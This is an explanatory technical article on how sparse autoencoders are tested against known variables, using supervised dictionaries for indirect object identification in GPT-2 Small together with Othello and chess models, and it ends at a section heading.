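# Testing sparse autoencoders against known variables: supervised dictionaries for indirect object identification, and Othello and chess models

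## Why test sparse autoencoders on variables that are already known?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of another, usually much larger, neural network. Without labels, it learns to rebuild each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few vectors from a large set, which it also learns. Researchers hope that each vector will represent one variable in the larger network's computation, such as the language of a text, the name of the person who receives a gift, or the square on which a chess piece stands.

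In most networks, nobody can directly check whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds the variables the network uses, because nobody has a list of them. There are a few exceptions. Researchers have worked out how GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, keeps track of two names in a simple kind of sentence, and they have found a representation of the board inside models trained on written records of Othello and chess games. For those networks, researchers can list the variables beforehand, locate them using labels, and then measure how much of them an SAE finds without labels.

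### Activations, directions and probes

A transformer language model splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or, in the Othello model, moves) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token position has a vector of numbers called its activation. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses Othello and chess models whose activations have 512 entries. Each layer reads the activation vector and adds its own output to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between token positions, for instance from the first mention of a name to the end of the sentence. A head's output is also a vector, and researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on it or on the residual stream.

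A single entry of such a vector seldom has a clear meaning. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that there is little reason to expect the residual stream's variables to line up with its individual entries. A variable is more likely to correspond to a direction. If "there is a knight on f3" corresponds to a direction in the 512-dimensional space, then activations from positions with that knight lie further along the direction than activations from positions without it. The general claim that meaningful variables correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for very many nearly perpendicular ones. In superposition, a network uses these to represent more variables than it has dimensions,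 which works if few of the variables are active at once. Superposition causes interference, meaning that a reading of one variable includes a little of every other variable whose direction overlaps with it.

Labels make it easy to find a direction for a variable. A linear probe takes an activation $a$, computes $w \cdot a + b$, and predicts "yes" when the result is above zero. Training, often by logistic regression, sets $w$ and $b$ so that the predictions match the labels. The vector $w$ is then a supervised direction for the variable. Another way to get one is to average the activations of all examples that share a value and subtract the overall average. An accurate probe shows that a weighted sum can recover the variable from the activation, but not that the network uses it.

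### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Suppose that every activation is a sparse sum of unknown vectors $g_1, g_2, \dots$, the true variables of the network, with most coefficients at zero. Cunningham and colleagues define the task as finding a dictionary in which every $g_j$ has a close match. The standard SAE attempts this with an encoder, which turns an activation into a list of non-negative numbers, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an activation:

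$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

$$\hat{a} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j d_j$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit $j$ of the SAE is a latent, with an activation strength $f_j$ on the given input and a fixed decoder vector $d_j$, which is a column of the decoder matrix. There are normally far more latents than dimensions; Karvonen and colleagues used 4,096 and 8,192 latents for their 512-dimensional activations. Training minimises

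$$\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

over a large collection of activations. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate between them. Decoder vectors must have length one. Without that rule, the SAE could dodge the penalty by making the vectors longer and the strengths smaller, with no gain in sparsity.

The variables $g_j$ do not appear in this objective. It rewards sparse, accurate reconstruction, and researchers rely on the assumption that the sparsest accurate reconstruction uses the network's own variables.

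The penalty in the standard SAE has the side effect of pushing the strengths of active latents below the values that would best rebuild the activation. The gated SAE addresses this by deciding which latents are on in one calculation and setting their strengths in another, with the penalty applied only to the first. The TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest latents on each input.

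### Good scores for the wrong latents

The two most common measures of an SAE follow from its two aims. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input, so a low L0 means a sparse description. Loss recovered measures how well the larger network still predicts the next token when researchers swap its activations for the SAE's reconstructions:

$$\frac{H_* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the network's ordinary prediction loss, $H_*$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. If these losses are 3.0, 3.7 and 10.0, the SAE has recovered 0.9 of the loss.

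An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately and sparsely without separating the variables they encode. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) gives an extreme example, using sentences that differ only in two names and the order of those names. An SAE with about 100,000 latents could have one latent for each combination of the two names and their order. It would reconstruct every activation almost perfectly with a single active latent, but no latent would represent either name on its own.

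Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) produced a real failure like that of the imaginary SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and generated artificial activations by summing about 20 of them for each. Then they trained four types of SAE, setting the number of latents to 3,200 and the target L0 to 20 to match the true values. To count the features each SAE had recovered, they compared the true directions with the decoder vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained roughly 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, which spreads the TopK budget over a whole batch of inputs, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features at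 a similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, which is closer to what happens in language models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. So SAEs with the same L0 and the same reconstruction quality differed about fivefold in the share of true features they recovered.

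The board-game models provide a milder example. Karvonen and colleagues found that their SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on L0 and loss recovered, but the larger ones were clearly better at representing the board.

Researchers can also evaluate an SAE by reading the inputs on which a latent is most active and giving the latent a name. Since SAEs have thousands of latents, a language model usually does this. It writes a description of the latent, and then it or a second model uses the description to predict where the latent will be active on new text. By this test, Cunningham and colleagues found SAE latents more interpretable than the directions from older methods such as principal component analysis, though the advantage shrank in later layers.

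Latents can score well on automated interpretability metrics without reflecting anything that the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings the interpretability scores were similar, especially for the larger models. This is probably because latents from the random networks tended to respond to one token or a handful of tokens, and "active on this particular word" describes such a latent accurately even though it requires no learned computation. In chess, Karvonen and colleagues saw a wide gap between trained and random networks when they scored latents against the board. Heap and colleagues argue that some of this difference may come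 from the data, because rare words already line up with concepts in ordinary text, while useful concepts in chess need not be rare.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a related check on Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, but randomised the SAE instead of the network. In one version, they let decoder vectors move during training but kept each vector's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The latents scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a normal SAE. This small gap is less damning because the decoders still had considerable freedom to learn. A unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point. When they fixed the encoder completely at random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. But because the milder restriction barely changed the score, interpretability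 is a poor test of whether an SAE has the right directions.

More elaborate benchmarks also have problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard suite for language models. Two of its metrics measure the effect on a probe of deleting the latents most closely tied to a concept. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, so they would rank an untrained SAE above a trained one. The most dependable metric in the audit uses small probes trained on the latents across 113 labelled data sets, but it still separated variants of a single SAE design poorly. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared metrics on two collections of photographs with labelled concepts. Only a set of matching scores and a metric called TAPAScore clearly separated trained SAEs from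 both an untrained SAE and random activations.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Once there is a known variable, scoring a latent against it becomes an ordinary classification problem. Take 100 chess positions, 20 of which have a knight on f3, and a latent that is active on 16 positions, 12 of them with the knight. Precision is the share of the latent's activity that is correct, 12 out of 16, or 0.75. Recall is the share of knight positions that the latent catches, 12 out of 20, or 0.60. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

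$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a latent with terrible recall scores low even if its precision is perfect. Makelov and colleagues state that an F1 score of $a$ guarantees that precision and recall are both at least $a/(2-a)$. For a fixed score $a$, one of the two is lowest when the other is at its maximum of 1. Calling the lower value $x$ and solving $2x/(1+x) = a$ gives $x = a/(2-a)$. An F1 of 0.8 therefore guarantees about 0.67 on both, and an F1 of 0.5 guarantees about 0.33.

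A latent can get a middling F1 on a common property without carrying any information about it. A latent that is active on every input has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the fraction $p$ of inputs for which the property is true, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. This is only 0.02 for a property that holds for 1% of inputs, but it is 0.52 for one that holds for 35% and 0.67 for one that holds for half, which is the same score as the knight latent above. Anyone reading an average F1 over many properties therefore needs to know how common each property is.

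F1 also ignores how strongly a latent is active. For example, a latent could be faintly active on the 80 positions without the knight and strongly active on the 20 with it. If any activity counts as "on", its F1 is 0.33, even though its strength identifies the knight without error. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem because it uses no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher activation than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5, while the latent in this example scores 1. The earlier knight latent scores 0.775 if only its on/off state is considered.

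AUROC can also make a classifier look too good when a property is rare, because false positives on a small share of the many negatives barely lower AUROC but can greatly reduce precision. On the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), linear probes reached an average AUROC of 0.9999 but an average F1 of 0.974.

### Three degrees of ground truth

Researchers can be more certain that a variable is present in some settings than in others. They can be sure in synthetic data, because they put the variables there. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate activations from 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. Some of the directions are correlated, and many are arranged in trees, so that a specific feature can be active only when its parent is. They recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, reasoning that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the unknown number of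 true features. The best design they tested, the Matryoshka SAE, whose early latents must be able to reconstruct the activation by themselves, reached a peak F1 of about 0.88, where a perfect score is 1. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision.

An SAE's failure on such data is informative because the linear representation hypothesis holds there by design, so the failure can't be explained by the hypothesis being false. Success would be less informative because, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede, real networks may contain phenomena that nobody has thought to simulate, and nobody knows how much correlation, hierarchy or superposition a realistic simulation should have. These choices affect the results. The typical overlap between two random directions is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions, so the features in the 100-dimensional test of Korznikov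 and colleagues overlap almost three times as much as those in SynthSAEBench, which probably accounts for part of the very low recovery in that test.

Karvonen and colleagues describe board games as an intermediate case between synthetic data and language. A short program can work out the exact position from the list of moves, so the labels contain no errors or judgement calls. But the network receives only the moves, so the claim that it tracks the board at all needs evidence from its behaviour and activations. Even if it does track the board, it may not divide it into the same pieces and squares as a chess player would.

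Natural language has no rule book, so the variables have to come from studying the model's mechanism. The best-known case is indirect object identification, where GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence like "When Alice and Paul got to the park, Paul handed a book to" with "Alice". Earlier work traced this behaviour to specific attention heads and the information that passes between them. Those findings support a short list of variables for these sentences, which are built from a template. The list is an interpretation that a better analysis could revise. Makelov and colleagues prefer such variables to concepts chosen because they make sense to people, since those concepts may not match anything in the model's computation.

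### What labels find and what an SAE finds

In each setting, researchers use labels to get the best supervised directions they can, use an SAE to get latents without labels, and put both through the same measurements. The supervised result shows what the SAE could have found. If a probe reads a variable almost perfectly from an activation and no latent matches it, the SAE has missed something that was there to find. A missing latent is only weak evidence against the SAE when the probe can't read the variable either. In SynthSAEBench, the probes' average F1 is 0.974 and the best SAE's is 0.88. This difference probably understates the gap, because the SAE average is taken over latents, each scored against the feature that its decoder vector matches best, and so leaves out any feature that no latent picked up.

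Labels give a probe a large advantage over an SAE. A probe is trained on labeled examples of one variable, while an SAE has to reconstruct the whole activation with a limited number of active latents. Makelov and colleagues therefore treat the performance of the supervised directions as a ceiling when judging an SAE's score. They also warn against requiring a one-to-one match, since an SAE may hold the same information in a different but equally useful form. For example, one latent might be active for a knight on f3 in the opening and another for a knight on f3 later in the game. If neither has false positives and each covers half the cases, either latent alone has an F1 of 0.67, but a rule that predicts the knight whenever at least one of them is active has an F1 of 1.

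## How is a supervised dictionary for indirect object identification built, and does it work?

In indirect object identification, a language model must complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". John appears twice, the second time as the subject (S) of the main clause. Mary appears once and is the indirect object (IO), the person who receives the book. The right answer is "Mary", and a short rule for finding it is to list the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

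Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by its logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the IO name minus that of the S name, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. At that value, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The IO name scored higher than the S name in 99.3% of the sentences.

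On the prompts that Makelov and colleagues used for testing, the model ranked the IO name above the S name about 99% of the time, but the IO name was its top prediction only about 91% of the time, because a third token sometimes ranked above both names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on another set of prompts. The logit difference is more sensitive than accuracy, since it changes when a component shifts some probability from one name to the other, even if the top prediction stays the same.

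### The circuit in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. At every token position, a head computes query, key and value vectors. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another gives an attention score. The head turns these scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. When a position gets a large weight, researchers say that the head attends to it. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head takes information from, and values determine what information it moves.

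Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that are responsible for most of the model's performance on this task. They worked backwards from the output using path patching. They ran the model on an ordinary sentence but, along one path through the network, replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. A sharp drop in the logit difference meant that the path carried information the model needed.

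Three main groups of heads correspond to the steps of the rule:

- Duplicate token heads operate at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads supply the same information by a longer route, with the help of heads that copy information from each token to the next.
- S-Inhibition heads operate at the last token, "to". They attend to the second "John" and move the information there into the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to the first "John".
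- Name mover heads also operate at the last token. They attend mainly to "Mary" and raise the logit of whatever name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues directly tested the name movers' role by calculating what these heads would output if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

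The S-Inhibition heads carry two signals. The token signal is the identity of the repeated name, and it lowers attention to that name wherever it occurs. The position signal is the place where the repeated name first occurred, and it lowers attention to that place whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues separated the two with sentences that reversed one signal and preserved the other. Both signals affected the name movers' attention, position more than token, and together they accounted for the whole average difference between attention to "Mary" and to the first "John".

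This account is incomplete. Wang and colleagues disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. When they disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, the backup name movers, took over the copying. When they disabled everything outside the circuit instead, the circuit retained 87% of the logit difference. But when they searched for the worst case, they found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, leaving a gap of up to 3.09 between their logit differences. That gap is nearly as large as the original logit difference of 3.56, so the full model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks.

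The circuit led to a successful prediction about the model's errors. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating the IO name as well should cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives her the milk, and the share of cases in which the model preferred "John" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit. Researchers still use the circuit as a fixed reference. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) checks its predictions about interventions on attention heads against the circuit, partly because earlier work had already established which head does what.

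### One vector for each value of each attribute

Makelov and colleagues took their variables from this circuit. They describe each prompt by three attributes: the IO name, the S name and the order of the two (Pos). Pos is ABB if the IO name comes first (Mary, John, John) and BAB if it comes second (John, Mary, John). S matches the token signal, Pos matches the position signal, and IO is what the name movers copy to the output.

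For a given place in the circuit, such as the output of one head at the last token, they approximate the activation $a(p)$ on a prompt $p$ by

$$\hat{a}(p) = \bar{a} + u_{\text{IO}=\text{IO}(p)} + u_{\text{S}=\text{S}(p)} + u_{\text{Pos}=\text{Pos}(p)}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over all prompts. The vector for one value of an attribute is the average activation for that value minus $\bar{a}$:

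$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a(p) \mid \text{IO}(p) = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a(p)]$$

This works because the prompts in which Mary is the indirect object have many different subjects and come in both orders. The effects of the subject and the order roughly cancel in the average, leaving what those prompts have in common.

Suppose that activations have only two entries. The overall mean is (1, 1), the mean for prompts with IO = Mary is (3, 1), and the mean for prompts with IO = Mike is (−1, 1). The vector for Mary is then (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0), and the vector for Mike is (−2, 0). To change Mary to Mike in an activation, researchers subtract the first vector and add the second. If a prompt about Mary has the activation (3.5, 0.2), the edited activation is

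$$(3.5, 0.2) - (2, 0) + (-2, 0) = (-0.5, 0.2)$$

The edit leaves the second entry unchanged, so any information there about the subject or the order survives. The result also differs from Mike's average, (−1, 1). In the first entry, the edited activation is 0.5 above Mike's average, just as the original was 0.5 above Mary's. This kind of edit preserves everything about the activation that the IO vectors do not explain.

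The formula resembles an SAE's reconstruction, with the overall mean in place of the decoder bias and exactly three active vectors. But it is more restrictive, because a latent's strength in an SAE can vary from input to input, while the vector for Mary always has the same length. Makelov and colleagues consider this reasonable for these prompts, where the indirect object either is Mary or is not. The full dictionary for one location is an example of superposition, because it has about 500 vectors while a single head's activations have 64 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues believed it to be the first such decomposition for a realistic language model task.

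### Variables that get a zero vector

A mean vector can only capture information that a linear probe could also use. For example, a yes-or-no variable might have half of its "yes" activations at (1, 0) and half at (−1, 0), with its "no" activations split evenly between (0, 1) and (0, −1). A curved boundary separates the two groups, so the activations contain the variable. But both groups have the mean (0, 0), so both vectors are zero, and no weighted sum of the two entries predicts the answer better than a guess.

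Makelov and colleagues use a theorem from earlier work on removing concepts from activations: the best logistic regression probe for a variable is no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the variable. With unlimited data, any variable therefore gets zero vectors exactly when a linear probe can learn nothing about it. This means researchers can include an irrelevant attribute without doing much harm, since its vectors will be close to zero. They will not be exactly zero because averages from a finite sample are noisy.

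### Attributes that tend to occur together

Averages give misleading vectors when attributes depend on each other. Suppose that Mary and Mike are the only indirect objects and are equally common. Their true contributions are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), while ABB contributes (0, 1) and BAB contributes (0, −1). If 80% of the Mary prompts and 20% of the Mike prompts have the order ABB, the average is (2, 0.6) for Mary and (1.2, 1) for ABB. The overall mean is zero, so these averages are also the vectors, and they reconstruct a Mary prompt in ABB order as (3.2, 1.6) instead of the correct (2, 1). The sum is too large because each vector includes part of the other attribute's effect, which is then counted twice.

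Least-squares regression avoids this by fitting all the vectors at the same time. It chooses them to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big\| a(p_k) - \bar{a} - u_{\text{IO}=\text{IO}(p_k)} - u_{\text{S}=\text{S}(p_k)} - u_{\text{Pos}=\text{Pos}(p_k)} \Big\|^2$$

over the $N$ prompts. At the minimum, each vector is still an average, but an average of what remains of the activation after subtracting the mean and the vectors for the other attributes. In the example, this recovers (2, 0) for Mary and (0, 1) for ABB, and the reconstruction is exact.

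Makelov and colleagues recommend least squares when attributes are dependent. They sampled the names and the order independently, and plain averages worked best of their methods in that case, so they used averages for their main results.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Makelov and colleagues computed vectors from 20,000 prompts for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads at the relevant tokens, and checked them on another 5,000. They used 216 names, so each name is the indirect object in roughly 93 of the 20,000 prompts. The names and their order can combine in about 93,000 ways, so most prompts in the second sample should contain a combination absent from the first. The check cannot cover new names, because the dictionary only has vectors for names in the first sample.

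They tested groups of heads that share a role, such as all the S-Inhibition heads, or the name movers together with their backups. Intervening on a group produces a larger effect than intervening on a single head, and it keeps the backup heads in the group from compensating for a change to the main ones.

The sufficiency score measures how well the model does the task when reconstructions replace the activations:

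$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{LD}(a \leftarrow \hat{a})]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{LD}]}$$

Here LD is the logit difference, and the arrow means "replace with". The denominator is the model's ordinary average, about 3.3 on these prompts. A score of 1 means the three vectors and the mean are enough to preserve the logit difference.

For necessity, Makelov and colleagues remove the reconstruction and keep the rest. They replace $a$ with $\bar{a} + (a - \hat{a})$, the average activation plus the reconstruction error. If the dictionary has captured everything relevant, the error contains nothing useful, and the model should do as badly as it does with the average alone. Replacing an activation with its average is called mean ablation. It preserves what all the prompts share, such as their grammar, and removes what distinguishes them. The score is

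$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|\text{LD}_{\text{error}} - \text{LD}_{\text{mean}}|}{|\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{mean}}|}$$

where the three values are average logit differences with the error retained, with mean ablation and with no intervention. If these are 0.6, 0.3 and 3.3, the score is 1 − 0.3/3.0 = 0.9.

The two scores are more informative together, because a useless dictionary can still have a high sufficiency score. Suppose mean ablation of a group of heads lowers the logit difference only from 3.3 to 2.3. If every vector in the dictionary is zero, the reconstruction is the mean, and the sufficiency score is still 2.3/3.3, or about 0.70. Its necessity score is 0, because removing zero vectors from the activations doesn't change the model's performance.

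Makelov and colleagues plotted both scores for six sets of locations, from the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads to the outputs of the name movers. They describe the supervised dictionaries as "quite successful" on the two tests and better than their first SAEs. Because a few prompts with huge logit differences could dominate a ratio of averages, they checked the distribution and found that the logit differences were concentrated near their mean.

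### Editing one attribute at a time

A dictionary could reconstruct activations perfectly without separating the attributes, as the imaginary SAE with a latent for every combination of names and order would. Makelov and colleagues therefore test the separation by editing activations. To change Mary to Mike, they replace Mary's IO vector with Mike's, as in the example above. They compare the result with a perfect edit, which they make by running the model on "When Mike and John went to the store, John gave a book to", taking the activation from the same location, and inserting it into the run on the original sentence. Edit accuracy is the share of edits after which the model predicts the same next token as it does with this true counterfactual activation.

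The correct effect of an edit depends on its location. An IO edit in the name movers' outputs should make the model predict the new name. A Pos edit in the S-Inhibition heads' outputs should make the model worse at the task, since the position signal will reduce attention to Mary's place instead of John's. If researchers change Pos in both the queries and the keys of the name movers, the signals match again, and performance should barely drop.

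Makelov and colleagues report that agreement between the supervised edits and the true counterfactual was always above 80% for IO and Pos. For S, a high score is no evidence of a good edit, because the unedited model already agreed with the counterfactual in most cases. This agreement is probably because the position signal still identifies the right name after the token signal has changed, which would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that position has the larger effect.

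Edit accuracy depends only on the model's top prediction, so it can miss damage to the other attributes. Makelov and colleagues therefore also trained linear probes to read IO, S and Pos from the activations at each location. After an IO edit, the IO probe should predict the new name, while the predictions of the S and Pos probes should not change. Probe accuracy was high overall, both for the edited attribute and for the ones meant to stay fixed. This result matters mainly at locations that represent more than one attribute, where an edit has to change one without disturbing the others. Many locations in the circuit represent both S and Pos, and the queries of one name mover, L10H0 (layer 10, head 0), represent all three attributes.

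### An unexpected result in head L10H0

The supervised vectors are interpretable by construction. The vector for IO = Mary is in use exactly when Mary is the indirect object, so its F1 score is 1 whether or not the model does anything with it. A harder test is whether the vectors explain the model's internal calculations.

Attention scores are suitable for this because they are dot products. If $q$ is the query at the last token and $k$ is the key at one of the names, the score is $q \cdot k / \sqrt{64}$. Replacing the query and the key with their reconstructions gives

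$$\frac{q \cdot k}{8} \approx \frac{(\bar{q} + q_{\text{IO}} + q_{\text{S}} + q_{\text{Pos}}) \cdot (\bar{k} + k_{\text{IO}} + k_{\text{S}} + k_{\text{Pos}})}{8}$$

which multiplies out into 16 terms, one for each pairing of a part of the query with a part of the key. Nothing in the way Makelov and colleagues computed the vectors forces any of these terms to be small, or to have a particular sign.

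In L10H0, most of the terms were close to zero. Apart from the constant term from the two means, three interactions between query and key stood out. The S vectors interacted at the first "John", and the Pos vectors interacted at both names. These are the token signal and the position signal, and both were expected. The third interaction, between the IO vectors at "Mary", was negative. So L10H0 reduces its attention to the correct name as well as the wrong one, and only the position signal makes it favour "Mary". The name movers in layer 9, L9H6 and L9H9, did not inhibit the IO name in this way.

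Makelov and colleagues then traced the IO information in L10H0's query by breaking down the contributions of earlier heads, treating the model's normalisation step as approximately linear. The S-Inhibition heads contributed S and Pos information but no significant IO information. The IO information came from L9H6 and L9H9, which copy "Mary" to the last token before layer 10 computes its queries, and L10H0 picks it up from there. This information also affects the output, since removing either the IO or the S information from L10H0's query changed the logit difference by about 0.5.

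This is some of the best evidence for the dictionary, because Makelov and colleagues used the vectors to find a detail that Wang and colleagues had not described, and could then trace it to particular heads. But the evidence depends on how they computed the vectors, since other methods gave patterns that were less sparse and harder to interpret.

### Are these the model's true features?

The tests can reject a bad dictionary. For example, one with attributes for the first, second and third name in the sentence did not approximate the model's behaviour well. But more than one dictionary can pass. Adding the same vector $c$ to every IO vector and subtracting it from every S vector gives a new dictionary with identical scores for sufficiency, necessity and edit accuracy. Each reconstruction contains one vector of each kind, so $c$ cancels. It also cancels in every edit, because edits use only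 the difference between two vectors for the same attribute. Subtracting the overall mean rules out this ambiguity by convention, but there are others, such as splitting each name's vector into a part shared by many names and a small correction. High scores support the claim that IO, S and Pos are separable in these activations, but they cannot establish that the model's basic units are one vector per name.

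The results also apply only to the prompts that went into the averages. The vector for IO = Mary is the average effect of having Mary as the indirect object in a few fixed templates. In the sentences that Wang and colleagues designed to cause errors, both names are repeated and the S-Inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which doesn't happen in the ordinary prompts. The three attributes that describe the ordinary prompts well may not be enough to describe these sentences.

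The dictionary can serve as a ceiling for SAEs even if it is not unique. But it has an advantage over them because it uses labels both when it is built and for every reconstruction. To reconstruct an activation, researchers look up the names and their order in the prompt and add the corresponding vectors. An SAE's encoder has to select from many overlapping vectors using only the activation.

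## Can SAE latents replace the supervised features in indirect object identification?

The supervised dictionary for indirect object identification (IOI) has one vector for each name, so changing the indirect object from Mary to Mike means subtracting Mary's vector and adding Mike's. An SAE's latents come without labels, and there may be no latent that is active exactly when Mary is the indirect object. To compare the two, Makelov and colleagues needed a way to edit with latents that did not assume each name had its own latent.

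An SAE could divide up the names differently and still be useful. Suppose each name has two latents and shares each of them with one other name. Mary is then the sum of a "Mary or Mike" latent and a "Mary or Anna" latent. Each is active on all the Mary prompts and on an equal number of prompts with the other name, so it has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of only 0.67 for Mary. Its decoder vector may also point well away from the supervised vector for Mary. But removing two latents and adding two others is enough to turn Mary into an unrelated name, and this can leave the subject and the order undisturbed. Makelov and colleagues report that their SAEs resembled this arrangement, with latents for small, overlapping groups of names, more than any other scheme they considered.

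### Moving towards the counterfactual activation

The editing test uses a source prompt and a target prompt that differ only in the attribute to change. If the source is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the target for an IO edit has Mike in Mary's place. Makelov and colleagues run GPT-2 Small on both prompts and take the activations $a_s$ and $a_t$ from the same location. The SAE reconstructs each one as its decoder bias plus a weighted sum of decoder vectors:

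$$\hat{a}_s = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \in L_s} \alpha_i d_i \qquad\qquad \hat{a}_t = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \in L_t} \beta_i d_i$$

Here $L_s$ and $L_t$ are the sets of latents active on the source and the target, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are their strengths. An edit subtracts a set of latents $R$ from the source activation and adds a set $A$, at the strengths they have on the target. With a limit of $k$ latents, the best edit is the one that ends up closest to the target activation:

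$$\min_{R \subset L_s,\; A \subset L_t,\; |R \cup A| \le k} \Big\| a_s - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i d_i + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i d_i - a_t \Big\|_2$$

No fast method is known for finding the exact optimum in general, so Makelov and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly makes the single change that helps most.

Suppose the source activation is $a_s = (2, 1)$ and the target activation is $a_t = (-2, 1)$, which are 4 apart, and the SAE has a bias of zero. On the source, a "Mary" latent contributes (1.8, 0) and a latent for the order contributes (0, 0.9). On the target, a "Mike" latent contributes (−1.9, 0) and the order latent contributes the same as before. Removing "Mary" would give (0.2, 1), which is 2.2 from the target, while adding "Mike" would give (0.1, 1), which is 2.1 away. The greedy algorithm therefore adds "Mike" first and then removes "Mary", which gives (−1.7, 1), 0.3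 from the target. The second entry stays at 1, although the SAE reconstructed it as 0.9, because the edit starts from the real activation and so keeps whatever the SAE did not reconstruct. Makelov and colleagues also tried editing the reconstructions, and the results were worse.

They edit all the heads in a group at once and compute edit accuracy as they did for the supervised dictionary. Their main comparison uses $k = 2$, which lets them remove one latent and add another, as in a supervised edit.

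Makelov and colleagues call this procedure a heuristic. Distance weights all directions equally, but the model may be very sensitive to some and insensitive to others, so the closest edit may not have the most accurate effect. They could have chosen latents by their effect on the logit difference instead, but distance takes little compute.

### Edits that replace too much

A low $k$ does not guarantee a precise edit. In the imaginary SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order, swapping the single active latent would change Mary to Mike with perfect edit accuracy, but only by replacing the entire reconstruction.

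Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. The weight of a latent is

$$\text{weight}(i) = \frac{(\alpha_i d_i) \cdot (\hat{a}_s - b_{\text{dec}})}{\|\hat{a}_s - b_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2}$$

The contributions $\alpha_i d_i$ of the active latents add up to $\hat{a}_s - b_{\text{dec}}$, so their weights add up to 1. In the example above, this sum is (1.8, 0.9), with a squared length of 4.05. The "Mary" latent has a weight of 3.24/4.05 = 0.8, and the order latent has a weight of 0.81/4.05 = 0.2. The magnitude of an edit is the total weight of the latents it removes, so it is 0.8 here and 1 for the imaginary SAE.

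An edit magnitude of 0.8 isn't necessarily bad, because if a head's output represents little besides the IO name, any correct edit of the name has to replace most of that output. It is more useful to compare the magnitude with the weight that the supervised edit removes at the same location. Latents with negative weights could also make a large edit look small by cancelling part of the total. About 31% of the weights in the task SAEs were negative, but they averaged only −0.002, so the cancellation hardly affects the results.

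### Choosing latents by fit or by label

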